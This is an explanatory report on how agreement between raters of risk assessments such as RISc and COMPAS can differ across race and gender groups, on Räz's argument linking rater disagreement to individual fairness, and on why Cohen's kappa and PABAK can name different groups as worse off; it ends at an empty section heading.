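# Differences in inter-rater reliability across race and gender groups, and what they mean for individual fairness

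## How people are rated, and what it means for raters to agree

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which people who independently rate the same person give the same rating. Researchers usually measure it for a whole sample, but it can differ between groups within it. If two raters agreed on 90 of every 100 men but only 80 of every 100 women, the women's results would depend more on who happened to rate them. A difference like this between groups of rated people is a reliability gap. It matters for fairness when ratings inform decisions about parole, grants, jobs or treatment.

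Suppose two probation officers fill in the same risk questionnaire about the same man, a few weeks apart and without talking to each other. One officer rates him "high risk" and the other "low risk". This case is invented, but *Reevaluating inter-rater reliability in offender risk assessment* (van der Knaap, Leenarts and colleagues, 2012) describes double assessments of this kind for 75 offenders in the Netherlands.

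### From the person to the decision

The man, an officer's record of him, the predicted risk and the eventual decision are separate things. In *Inter-Rater Reliability is Individual Fairness*, the philosopher Räz (2023) writes i for the person and x(i) for the rating, which is the list of features that a rater records for i. Officer r produces the rating x_r(i) and officer s produces x_s(i). A risk assessment instrument consists of a questionnaire and a formula f that turns a rating into a predicted risk of reoffending. The two predictions for the man are f(x_r(i)) = high and f(x_s(i)) = low. Since the man and the formula are the same in both cases, the difference comes entirely from the ratings.

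To rate an offender with RISc, the Dutch instrument, a single officer reads the offender's file, interviews the offender and uses their own judgement to score 61 items on matters such as housing, debts, drug use and attitudes to crime. On most items, 0 means no problems, 1 some problems and 2 significant problems. A fixed formula then adds up the items within each section, weights the sections by how strongly earlier research links them to reconviction, and sorts the total into low, medium or high risk.

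Officers can disagree at several points before the formula is applied. In *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US government agency, lists subjective items, uneven training, heavy workloads and typing errors as causes, and considers some disagreement inevitable as long as staff score by hand. Agreement also depends a good deal on the kind of item. In the Dutch study, all seven items on education and work reached at least moderate agreement, but only one of the eight items on thinking and behaviour did. This is roughly what one would expect, since a diploma is easier to check than impulsivity.

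Raters can also differ in how they interview, and researchers disagree about whether reliability studies should count that difference. In an earlier British study of OASys, the model for the Dutch instrument, about 60 practitioners scored each of three cases from a DVD in which actors played offenders. Every rater of a case saw the same interview. Van der Knaap and colleagues objected that officers normally ask their own questions, so a fixed film leaves out part of what happens in practice. Their point seems right from the point of view of the person being rated. If a man gets a worse score because one officer never asked about his new job, his score still depends on who rated him.

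A disagreement in the ratings does not always change the result of the formula. If r scores one item 1 and s scores it 2, the totals may fall in the same category, and then f(x_r(i)) = f(x_s(i)) although x_r(i) ≠ x_s(i). The same small disagreement can change the result if the total is near a cut-off or the item carries a lot of weight.

The case of Glenn Rodríguez, described in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), suggests how much one evaluator's answer can change a score. In July 2016, a New York parole board denied him parole after 26 years in prison, citing his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument. One item asks the evaluator, "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" His evaluator had ticked yes, although Rodríguez had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. When he compared forms with other prisoners,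 he found men who had been violent in the past two years but whose evaluators had ticked no. Another prisoner was reassessed with only this answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) gives the usual COMPAS cut-offs as 1–4 for low, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high, so that is a move from high to low. The comparison wasn't designed as a reliability study, and it is unclear whether two different evaluators filled in the two forms. But it makes the "high" and "low" ratings in the opening example more plausible.

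The last step is to turn the prediction into a decision, and institutions differ in how closely they tie the two. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score and left prison that May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), so the board was evidently not bound by the score. In the New Mexico jail that Severson studied, staff overrode the COMPAS recommendation in about 4.8 percent of cases. In Louisiana, by contrast, state law bars prisoners with a moderate or high risk rating from pleading their case before the parole board at all, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2025. ProPublica found that about 13,000 people have such ratings, though not all of them are otherwise eligible for parole. The Louisiana tool relies on factors that a prisoner cannot change, so two raters probably have less room to differ over it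 than over a question about someone's attitude. But if one rater puts a prisoner below the threshold and another puts the same prisoner above it, the board cannot correct for the difference.

### Agreement, consistency and validity

Agreement between raters only means something if they work independently and from the same instructions, and *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), a paper on measurement in language technology, builds both conditions into its definition. To measure inter-rater reliability, a researcher needs at least two ratings of every person in the sample. The data then look like this, with invented results for six people:

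| Rated person i | Group | f(x_r(i)) | f(x_s(i)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | high | low |
| 2 | man | low | low |
| 3 | man | medium | medium |
| 4 | woman | medium | low |
| 5 | woman | low | low |
| 6 | woman | high | medium |

The officers agree on three of the six people. Researchers summarize such a table with a single statistic, and the Dutch study used one that runs from 0, for agreement no better than chance, to 1, for perfect agreement. The statistic was 0.68 for the total RISc score, which was available for 60 of the 75 offenders. Agreement can be lower in everyday practice than in research settings. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools* (2025), a systematic review of instruments for violent extremism, found values between 0.76 and 0.93 on a comparable scale in research settings. In one of the two studies that tested raters in the field, the values were between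 0.47 and 0.80.

Two officers may rate the same man differently and both be right if his circumstances change between interviews, for example because he loses his home. In the Dutch study, the gap between assessments averaged 31 days, longer than planned, and reached 136 days in one case. The study describes the problems being rated as unlikely to change on their own within a month. That is plausible, but it is much harder to say of an earlier Canadian study it discusses, in which the ratings were a year apart on average.

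Intra-rater reliability is a single rater's consistency over time, meaning whether officer r would give the man the same rating again from the same evidence. An officer can be very consistent and still disagree with everyone else in the office. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* found a similar pattern, though its raters judged interventions rather than people, scoring the relevance of pharmacists' interventions in German hospitals. When 61 of the 79 raters repeated the exercise after 14 days, their consistency with themselves counted as good on all three dimensions of the tool. Agreement between raters was poor on all three. The two results use different statistics with different thresholds, so the contrast is rougher than the labels suggest.

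Validity concerns the quality of the ratings and predictions. The Bureau of Justice Assistance considers a risk assessment instrument valid if it measures what it should, namely the likelihood of reoffending. *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* (Bandalos, 2018) points out that psychologists have no single agreed definition of validity, but the Bureau's is enough here.

Reliability is necessary for validity in the sense that an instrument can be accurate for every rater only if the raters agree. If f(x_r(i)) is "high" and f(x_s(i)) is "low", at most one of the two can be correct. One officer might still be right every time, even if others disagree. In the American testing standards, AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) accordingly treats variation in scores across qualified raters as a source of error.

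There is some evidence that scoring error makes risk assessments less accurate. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a study in which Duwe and Rocque compared hand-scored and automated versions of a Minnesota instrument. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Where the officers' agreement was only "good" by the usual rule of thumb, that chance was 0.05 lower with hand scoring than with automation. They estimated that scoring at that level of agreement would produce more than 1,000 extra misclassifications among the roughly 8,000 people Minnesota releases from prison each year. In *Reliability and Validity Study of the LSI-R Risk Assessment Instrument, Final Report*, Austin, Coleman and colleagues (2003) likewise concluded that unreliable items lowered the validity of a widely used questionnaire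 in Pennsylvania prisons. According to a review that the Bureau cites, fewer than 4 percent of studies evaluating risk assessment tools looked at inter-rater reliability.

Reliability is not sufficient for validity, because raters can agree on something false. Suppose the man's file lists a conviction that belongs to somebody else. Both officers copy it, both rate him "high", and the table shows perfect agreement. Shared prejudice would have the same effect. Van der Knaap and colleagues overlook this when they infer from their results that the information reaching judges is "largely free from rater bias". Their data can show that officers rarely differ in their biases, but can't rule out biases that officers have in common.

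### Individual and group fairness

Why treat disagreement as a matter of fairness at all, rather than of accuracy? The link runs through an idea that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned into a formal condition: people who are similar with respect to the task at hand should get similar treatment. This is individual fairness. With x and x′ for two people's features and f for the rule that assigns outcomes, the condition is

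D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how much the two people differ for the purpose in question, D measures how much their outcomes differ, and D may never exceed d.

For example, two people apply for a training course that allots its places partly by lottery. Someone has judged them nearly equal in the respects that matter, at a distance of d = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule gives one applicant a 0.70 chance of a place and the other 0.55. For a yes-or-no outcome, D can be the difference between the two chances, which here is 0.15. Because D is greater than d, the rule is unfair to this pair. If the second applicant's chance were 0.62, D would be 0.08, which the condition allows.

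Hard cut-offs do badly by this standard. If f can only output yes or no, D is either 0 or 1, so it is 1 for two applicants just either side of the line, however alike they are. Dwork and colleagues let f assign probabilities, which makes gradual differences possible. Individual fairness limits how differently a rule may treat people, but it does not ensure that the rule treats them well. Refusing everyone satisfies the condition, since all the outcomes are then identical.

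Individual fairness depends almost entirely on the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and they admit that obtaining it is among the hardest parts of their approach. Whatever measure is chosen, d(x, x) = 0, because nobody differs from themselves. Räz uses this to argue that two raters who disagree about a person thereby breach individual fairness.

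Group fairness compares whole groups. Its simplest version, statistical parity, requires the people who receive an outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the population. A parole board, for example, would have to release the same share of men as of women. Dwork and colleagues regard parity as insufficient by itself because a board could meet this requirement by weighing the men's cases carefully and choosing the women at random.

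### The group of the rated and the group of the rater

Race and gender can enter the table of ratings through the rows, which are the people rated, or through the columns, which are the raters, and the two are easy to confuse. Sorting the rows by group shows whether raters agree less about some groups than others. In the six invented cases, the officers agree on two of the three men and one of the three women, but six cases are too few to establish a reliability gap. Who r and s are doesn't matter for this comparison, as long as they rate both groups under the same conditions.

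Sorting raters into groups, such as by professional background, shows whether different groups agree with each other and whether one group agrees more among its own members than another does. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) had physicians, health equity experts and consumers assess language models' answers, and calculated reliability separately for each group. Consumers agreed less among themselves than the other groups did on one of the two statistics used. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, three experts agreed poorly on every factor, and the analysis traced their disagreement to different clinical schools of thought. These findings describe the raters and don't show whether anyone being rated is worse off than anyone else.

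This report is mainly about whether raters agree less about members of some racial or gender groups than about members of others. Differences among the raters can also create a gap in agreement. If pairs of officers from different backgrounds rated most of the women, and pairs from the same background rated most of the men, the pairing alone could explain a gap between women and men. Researchers have to give both groups comparable raters before they can attribute a gap to the race or gender of the people being rated.

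Comparing reliability across groups also requires enough people in each group, and ordinary reliability studies often have too few. Of the 75 offenders in the Dutch sample, ten were women and 27 were of non-Western origin. Van der Knaap and colleagues checked that this mix resembled the wider population of assessed offenders, but reported reliability only for the sample as a whole.

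## The argument that disagreement between raters is unfair to the individual

If one officer rates a man "high" and another rates him "low", and nothing about him has changed, at least one of them has probably made a mistake. It is less obvious that he has been treated unfairly, but Räz argues that this follows from the definition of individual fairness, with hardly any extra assumptions.

### The argument and its proof

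The condition for individual fairness is D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′), where the distance d usually compares the features in people's records. Räz's first premise is that d should compare the people themselves. Suppose officer r scores the man's housing problems as 1 and officer s scores them as 2, which puts the two records at a distance of 0.2. If d compares records, the predictions may differ by up to 0.2, as they could for two men whose housing problems really were slightly different. But both records describe the same man, and his housing problems don't depend on which officer scores them.

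Dwork and colleagues seem to agree, if only in passing. They remark that they apply the condition to a set of real individuals rather than to every possible way of encoding them.

Without the premise, only the formula f has to be fair, and f is perfectly consistent because the same input always produces the same output. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, makes this point about machine-learning models in general. With the premise, Räz compares people, so the condition covers the whole process from the man to the prediction, including the officers' work.

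His second premise is that nobody differs from himself, so d(i, i) = 0. Dwork and colleagues build this into their definition of a distance. Together, the premises imply that two officers' predictions for the same man must be the same. If f(x_r(i)) is "high" and f(x_s(i)) is "low", then D is above 0 while d is 0, which violates the condition.

Räz turns this into a proposition by adding two assumptions. The first is that the distance between people is discrete: d(i, i′) is 0 if i and i′ are the same person and 1 if they are different people. The other is that the distance between predictions, D, always lies between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, a breach of individual fairness with respect to i occurs if and only if

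f(x_r(i)) ≠ f(x_s(i))

The proof is short. Suppose there is a breach somewhere, so that D(f(x_r(i)), f(x_s(i′))) > d(i, i′). D is at most 1, so d(i, i′) must be less than 1. The only such value that a discrete distance can take is 0, so i and i′ are the same person. The breach then comes down to D(f(x_r(i)), f(x_s(i))) > 0, which means that the two predictions for i differ. In the other direction, if the predictions for i differ, D is above 0 and d(i, i) is 0, so there is a breach. (This step needs D to be above 0 for any two different predictions, which is true of a metric in the strict sense.)

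One direction of Räz's proof needs weaker assumptions than the other, although he doesn't dwell on this. Showing that disagreement breaches individual fairness requires only d(i, i) = 0, meaning that the distance between a person and themselves is zero. This holds for any distance a regulator might choose, so this half of the result is very robust. Showing that every breach involves disagreement requires both assumptions, because together they exclude every other kind of unfairness. Without them, reliability is only one part of individual fairness.

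A ten-point score such as COMPAS shows why D must not exceed 1. If D were the difference in points, two different prisoners with scores of 2 and 8 would be 6 apart. That is more than 1, so it would count as a breach even though nobody has claimed that the two are alike. Dividing by 9, the largest possible difference, gives 0.67 and no breach. Räz suggests that anyone who also wants fairness between different people can drop the limit on D, but it makes more sense to change d. With the discrete distance still in place and D measured in points, every prisoner would have to score within one point of every other prisoner, whatever they had done.

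The proposition also treats all disagreements alike, so scores of 6 and 7 for the same prisoner are as much a breach as scores of 1 and 10. On a fine enough scale, raters would disagree about almost everybody, so for numerical scores the size of the disagreement is more informative than whether there is any.

### From one man to a reliability gap

Reliability studies cover whole samples, so Räz interprets their results as the total individual unfairness in the sample. On this interpretation, a difference in reliability between racial or gender groups is a difference in individual fairness between them. He calls the question of such differences important and little studied, and addresses it in a companion paper.

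Räz doesn't spell out the addition, but it is easy for yes-or-no predictions. Because d(i, i) = 0, the size of the breach for person i is D, which is 1 if the officers disagree and 0 if they agree. The average breach in a group is therefore the share of its members on whom the officers disagree, or one minus the observed agreement. If officers agree on 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the average breach is 0.10 for the men and 0.20 for the women. Räz recommends Cohen's kappa for such data. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it differs from this average, and the choice between the two can change which group looks worse off.

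Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Räz's note, but earlier and later work on individual fairness is relevant to most steps of its argument.

### When there is only one rating

Usually only one officer fills in the questionnaire. The 75 Dutch offenders had two assessments each because a study required it. For everyone else, the second prediction is only what another officer would have produced. Can a person complain of unfairness on the basis of an assessment that nobody made?

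Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, a computer science paper from 2025, would probably say no even if the second form did exist. They hold that fairness always involves comparing how different individuals fare. Their example is a student whom a university rejects and who later graduates with distinction somewhere else. The later success may only show that the university made a mistake. If the student can point to a friend with lower grades who got in, the complaint of unfairness becomes much more convincing. By this reasoning, a second form that rates our man "low" is evidence of error and nothing more. (Their formal definition counts feature vectors instead of people, so it wouldn't exclude two different records of one man. The reasoning behind it would.)

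American constitutional law contains a similar idea. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces individual fairness to the Supreme Court's principle that the law should treat "similarly situated" persons alike. In a 1996 case it cites, the court held that a defendant alleging racial discrimination in prosecution must show that similarly situated people of a different race were not prosecuted, so this claim also requires a comparison with other people.

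One answer is that consistency also applies to the decisions people would make, not just those they have made. Binns links individual fairness to Aristotle's maxim that like cases deserve like treatment, and to the view of some legal philosophers that judges who face identical cases should reach the same conclusion. A court can fall short of this standard even in a case that only one judge hears, if another judge would have decided it differently. Binns adds that legal scholars don't all value consistency this highly, and that many defend discretion.

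A better answer, which is not in Räz's note, is to replace the hypothetical form with a real person. Suppose another man, j, is like i in every relevant respect. Dwork and colleagues allow a distance of 0 between different people, so d(i, j) = 0. Officer r rates i "high", and officer s, who gets j's case, rates him "low". Now D is 1 and d is 0, and both ratings are real. If the officers would disagree about men like these, such pairs will eventually turn up in a busy office. Glenn Rodríguez made this kind of complaint when he compared his COMPAS form with those of other prisoners. On this view, rating one person twice is mainly a convenient way to measure inconsistency that also occurs between people, because it is easier to send one offender to two officers than to find two offenders who are known to be exactly alike.

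A drawback of this answer is that Rodríguez's comparison wouldn't count under Räz's discrete distance, where d(i, j) is 1 for any two different people.

### If chance decides who the rater is

A more technical objection concerns randomness. Dwork and colleagues wrote their condition for a rule M that gives each person i a probability distribution over outcomes, M(i), and then draws an outcome from it. Räz considers only rules without a random element. But from the man's point of view, the choice of officer may well be random, because he gets whoever is free that week. Räz doesn't discuss how this affects his argument. The derivations that follow use Dwork and colleagues' definitions but are neither theirs nor Räz's.

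Suppose the office assigns r or s with equal probability. The man then has a 0.5 chance of "high" and a 0.5 chance of "low", and this is his M(i). Dwork and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions P and Q by adding up the differences in probability over all outcomes and halving the total:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Before the draw, the distance between the man's distribution and itself is ½(|0.5 − 0.5| + |0.5 − 0.5|) = 0, which equals d(i, i), so there is no breach. After the draw, officer r gives "high" with probability 1 and officer s gives "low" with probability 1. The distance between these two distributions is ½(|1 − 0| + |0 − 1|) = 1, which is the largest possible breach.

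M assigns one distribution to each person, and the distance from anything to itself is 0, so no rule can violate the original condition for a single person, whatever the numbers are. Räz gets his result by comparing two rules, one for each officer, although he writes them as one.

Dwork and colleagues deliberately allow lotteries. If two equally qualified applicants each have a 0.70 chance of a place on a training course, the fairness condition holds even if only one gets in. Anyone who counts different results after the draw as a breach would have to call this lottery unfair too, and explain why.

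But judging fairness only by people's chances before the draw has consequences that are at least as hard to accept. If officers tossed a coin to rate each offender, everyone would face the same distribution of ratings and the condition would hold, yet any two officers would give different ratings to about half of the people they both rated. Few people would want a parole system like this. It is arguably unfair as well as inaccurate, because a lottery makes sense for places on a course when there are too few of them, but "low" ratings are not scarce, so an agency has no need to ration them by chance.

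Raters are often not assigned at random. If r covers the north of a city and s the south, a man in the north is certain to get r. His distribution puts probability 1 on "high", and that of a similar man in the south puts probability 1 on "low". This breaches individual fairness before any draw, but the breach is again between two people.

Räz's claim about groups holds up better here than his claim about the individual. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen officer would rate a given person "high". If two officers are chosen independently, the probability that one rates the person "high" and the other "low" is 2q(1 − q). This is 0.5 when q = 0.5, 0.18 when q = 0.1, and 0 when all officers agree.

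Suppose every woman in a sample is paired with a man who is like her in every relevant respect, so that d = 0 within each pair. If the condition holds before the draw, the two people in a pair have the same q, so officers are equally likely to disagree about either of them. There is then no reliability gap beyond sampling error. A larger gap therefore means that some women and men who are alike have different chances of a "high" rating. This breaches individual fairness in the original sense, and the argument doesn't assume that a person can be compared with himself.

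The pairs don't have to be perfectly matched. Two people's values of 2q(1 − q) differ by at most twice as much as their values of q. So if the average breach is 0.20 for the women and 0.10 for the men, the condition can hold only if the people in each pair differ by at least 0.05 on average.

Equal reliability, however, doesn't imply that similar people are treated alike. If a man's chance of a "high" rating is q = 0.1 and a similar woman's is q = 0.9, officers disagree equally often about both, so reliability is the same even though her chance is 0.8 greater.

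### What the discrete distance leaves out

A formula that rates every man "low" and every woman "high" passes Räz's test with perfect reliability in both groups, as long as the officers record sex correctly. For a man and a woman, D and the discrete distance d are both 1, so the condition holds. It also holds when different officers rate the same person, because they always get the same prediction. Such blatant discrimination is first on Dwork and colleagues' list of practices that they wanted their condition to prevent.

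Räz knew about this problem, since a general version of it already appears in the 2022 preprint of *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023), before the note on raters. The paper proves that if the features identify each person uniquely, for instance because they include DNA or fingerprints, and if d is discrete and D is at most 1, then every possible rule satisfies individual fairness. Each officer, taken alone, is therefore fair by this standard no matter how they rate people, and only a comparison between officers can reveal a breach.

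A stricter distance helps, but it can still leave many people unprotected. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and the distance sorts people into two clusters by something like credit score. The lower cluster contains 90 percent of the minority and an equal number of other people. The condition requires similar treatment within each cluster, but not between them. A hostile lender can therefore show everyone in the lower cluster an insulting advertisement, which drives away 90 percent of the minority and, by these figures, only 10 percent of everyone else.

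Räz shows that someone can also manipulate scores without breaching the condition. Suppose a fair rule scores job applicants from 0 to 1, and many members of one group score between 0.5 and 0.6. A manipulator "folds" the scale at these points. They leave scores up to 0.5 unchanged, reverse those between 0.5 and 0.6 so that 0.6 becomes 0.4, and subtract 0.2 from those above 0.6. No two applicants are further apart than before, so the condition still holds. But within the folded range, the better applicants now rank below the worse ones, and most of the people affected belong to one group.

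Reliability is even easier to manipulate. If two officers' ratings lead to the same prediction, they will still do so after any change to the formula's output, including folding. Merging categories can increase agreement but never reduce it. In the invented table of six people, the officers agreed on two of the three men and one of the three women. If the agency merged "low" and "medium", they would agree on two out of three in both groups, and the gap would disappear without anyone changing a rating. A formula that returned "high" for everyone would produce perfect agreement. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a corresponding case, "universal rejection", in which a college turns down every applicant, including those who would have succeeded.

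### The dispute over similarity

The obvious remedy is to choose a distance that recognises when two different people are alike. Most of the philosophical criticism of individual fairness is about whether anyone can do this. Fleisher raises several problems besides universal rejection. If people's judgements determine the distance, it may reflect their implicit biases. Deciding which features are relevant already takes moral judgement, so the condition can't be what defines fairness. For many tasks, the values involved are incommensurable, which makes a single scale of similarity impossible.

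Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers letting a second algorithm choose the distance by finding the features that best predict the outcome. Two people would then be similar if they share those features. But the second algorithm might also be unfair. Testing it with the same condition would start a regress, and testing it with another criterion raises the question of why that criterion isn't enough by itself. Equally accurate models also often rely on different features, so each would produce a different distance, and Eva sees no principled way to choose among them.

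There is some evidence that ordinary people don't agree either. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 participants pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. In each pair, a model had classified one defendant as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal histories were almost evenly split, calling the difference fair in 54 percent of their judgements. Adding the defendants' race, sex or age changed this figure by less than five percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study still concludes that a measure of similarity should include age and sex and ignore race, though this conclusion seems to rest more on participants' written reasons and on legal arguments than on the ratings.

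These problems do not arise when both ratings are of the same person. His race is the same both times and his age is very nearly the same, so nobody has to decide whether either is relevant to similarity. This is an advantage of Räz's argument, and perhaps the best reason to take an interest in it. But the argument avoids the hardest problem with individual fairness by giving up nearly everything individual fairness was meant to do.

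The advantage doesn't extend to groups in the same way. Researchers can measure a reliability gap between women and men without a theory of similarity, but to infer from the gap that similar women and men are treated unequally, they must decide which women and men are similar.

Eva proposes comparing groups instead. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait in question, such as the share who reoffend. "Base rate tracking" requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to match the difference between their base rates. This criterion doesn't rely on similarity between individuals, but it can miss unreliable rating entirely. Suppose disagreement among officers raises some women's risk scores by 0.2 and lowers as many others by the same amount. The women's average stays the same, so base rate tracking holds as well as it did before, even though each woman's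 score depends on which officer she got. Eva concedes a similar point, that swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified member of a group makes no difference to the criterion. He replies that other group measures, such as equal error rates, would catch many realistic cases. But those measures require knowing who reoffended, which can take years to find out, while a second rating is available much sooner.

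### Individual unfairness in the aggregate

An average over all the women in a sample doesn't describe any one woman, so a reliability gap between groups may have nothing to do with individual fairness. Binns thinks that individual fairness is itself a kind of group fairness. A model gives the same outcome to everyone with the same features, so each combination of features in effect defines a group, and nobody is assessed individually. Räz disagrees because, if the features are rich enough to tell any two people apart, each of these groups has only one member.

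That seems right about the condition, and the discrete distance between people is the extreme case. But Binns is right about the instruments. Two men with the same scores on all 61 items of the Dutch questionnaire get the same risk category, no matter how much they differ otherwise or how well their officers agree. Perfect reliability would ensure that the outcome didn't depend on the officer, but it wouldn't make the prediction any more individual.

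Eva sees a problem with individual criteria because an individual has no internal statistics. A group has a base rate and an average score, whereas a single person either reoffends or doesn't. Eva leaves open whether there is a way around this, and repeated ratings arguably provide one. If ten officers rate a man and seven choose "high", he has his own distribution of ratings, which shows how much his prediction depends on the officer without reference to anyone else. Most studies have only two ratings per person, which either agree or disagree, so researchers can only get a rate by averaging over a group.

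Averaging keeps a link to particular people that ordinary group measures lose. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a violation of statistical parity doesn't identify anybody who could complain, and propose measuring mistreatment person by person and then comparing the group averages. A reliability gap is also a difference between averages of individual results. In the example, the 0.20 for women comes from 20 particular women, each with two forms that lead to different predictions.

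However, the gap can shrink for bad reasons. If officers began rating men so carelessly that they agreed on only 80 out of 100, the gap would vanish, but ten more men would suffer a breach and no woman would be better off. Ben-David and colleagues describe a similar problem with individual fairness. If a rule accepts one of many similar applicants and rejects the rest, the easiest way to make it fair is to reject that applicant too.

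They also prove that a measure can't detect structural injustice unless it identifies who in a comparison is worse off. This is a reason not to read too much into reliability gaps, because D is the same whether the official prediction was the harsher or the milder of the two. Suppose officers disagree about 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, and the parole board received the "high" prediction for all 20 women and the "low" prediction for all 20 men. There is no reliability gap, but every disagreement went against a woman or in favour of a man. To notice this, a researcher has to record which of the two ratings was the official one.

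## Why two agreement statistics can name different groups as worse off

Suppose two officers independently rate 100 people from each of two groups as "high" or "low" risk. They disagree about 20 people in group A and 14 in group B, so group A seems worse off. But Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for such data, is 0.60 for group A and about 0.45 for group B, so a researcher who reported only kappa would conclude that group B is worse off. The same thing happens with real ratings.

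### From four counts to a statistic

Two officers' yes-or-no ratings of n people fit into a table with four counts. Here "yes" is a prediction of "high".

| | r: high | r: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: high | a | b | a + b |
| s: low | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

The officers agree about a + d people, so the observed agreement is p_o = (a + d)/n. In group A, a and d are both 40 and b and c are both 10, which gives 0.80. In group B, a is 8, d is 78, and b and c are both 7, which gives 0.86.

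Some of this agreement could be luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compare it to flipping two coins at once, which will show the same side about half the time. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for this. His estimate of chance agreement supposes that each officer gives as many "high" ratings as before, but hands them out without regard to the other officer's ratings:

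p_c = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

Kappa is the officers' improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement they could have made:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

In group A, each officer rates half the people "high", so chance agreement (p_c) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. In group B, each officer rates only 15 of the 100 people "high". Chance agreement is much higher, at 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, because two officers who usually say "low" will often say it about the same person. Kappa is 0.115/0.255, or about 0.45.

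Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed an alternative in 1993, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. They replace a and d by their average, do the same for b and c, and work out kappa for the new table. For group B, the new table has 43 people whom both officers rate "high", 43 whom both rate "low", and 7 of each disagreement. In a table like this, each officer always rates half the people "high", so chance agreement is always 0.5 and the formula shrinks to

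PABAK = 2p_o − 1

PABAK is 0.60 for group A and 0.72 for group B, so by this measure the officers rate group A less reliably. By kappa, they rate group B less reliably.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both officers say "high" | 40 | 8 |
| Both officers say "low" | 40 | 78 |
| Only s says "high" | 10 | 7 |
| Only r says "high" | 10 | 7 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
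| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.72 |

### Where the two statistics part

Byrt and colleagues also defined two indices that account for the whole difference between kappa and PABAK. The prevalence index, PI = (a − d)/n, is 0 if the officers agree on as many "high" ratings as "low" ones, and approaches 1 or −1 if nearly all their agreement is on one category. The bias index, BI = (b − c)/n, is the difference between the shares of people whom the two officers rate "high". "Bias" here only means that one officer is harsher than the other, not that either is prejudiced against a group. The identity is

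κ = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

The two officers' shares of "high" ratings add up to 1 + PI and differ by BI, so chance agreement, p_c, equals (1 + PI² − BI²)/2. Substituting this into the formula for kappa and multiplying the numerator and denominator by 2 gives the identity.

In group B, PI is (8 − 78)/100 = −0.70 and BI is 0. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.23/0.51, or about 0.45, as before. In group A both indices are 0, so kappa and PABAK are equal.

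At any fixed level of agreement below 100%, a lopsided split between "high" and "low" reduces kappa. More surprisingly, a difference in harshness between the officers increases it. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes two tables in which the raters agree on 60 of 100 cases and PI is 0.20. In one, the 40 disagreements split evenly, 20 each way, and kappa is 0.17. In the other, they split 35 to 5, because one rater says "yes" to 75 cases and the other to 45, and kappa is 0.24. It is hard to see why anyone would be better off with the second pair of raters, despite their higher kappa.

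Reversals like the one between groups A and B also occur in practice. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compared two sources of automatic reminders about patients' care. For a reminder about high blood sugar, kappa was 0.28 and PABAK was 0.91. For a reminder that a blood pressure check was due, kappa was 0.34 and PABAK was 0.33. The sources agreed far more often about blood sugar, but they nearly always agreed that no reminder was needed (PI was −0.93), so kappa was lower. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, the health equity study of language models, found that physicians generally did at least as well as the other groups of raters on Randolph's kappa, which, like PABAK, uses a fixed figure for chance agreement. On Krippendorff's alpha, which estimates chance agreement from the ratings, the health equity experts generally did at least as well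 as the other groups. *Reliability Gaps Between Groups in COMPAS Dataset* (Räz, 2024) found a reversal between White and non-White defendants in a simulation.

A little algebra shows when to expect one. Kappa can also be written as

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_c)

which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. In group A, the officers disagree about 20 people where chance would produce 50. In group B, they disagree about 14 where chance would produce 25.5. So they disagree less often about B, but they have removed a smaller share of the disagreement that chance would produce. If each officer still rated 15 members of group B "high", kappa would rank B below A at anything above 10.2 disagreements, and PABAK only at more than 20. Anywhere in between, the two statistics point to different groups.

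### Whether to correct for chance and prevalence

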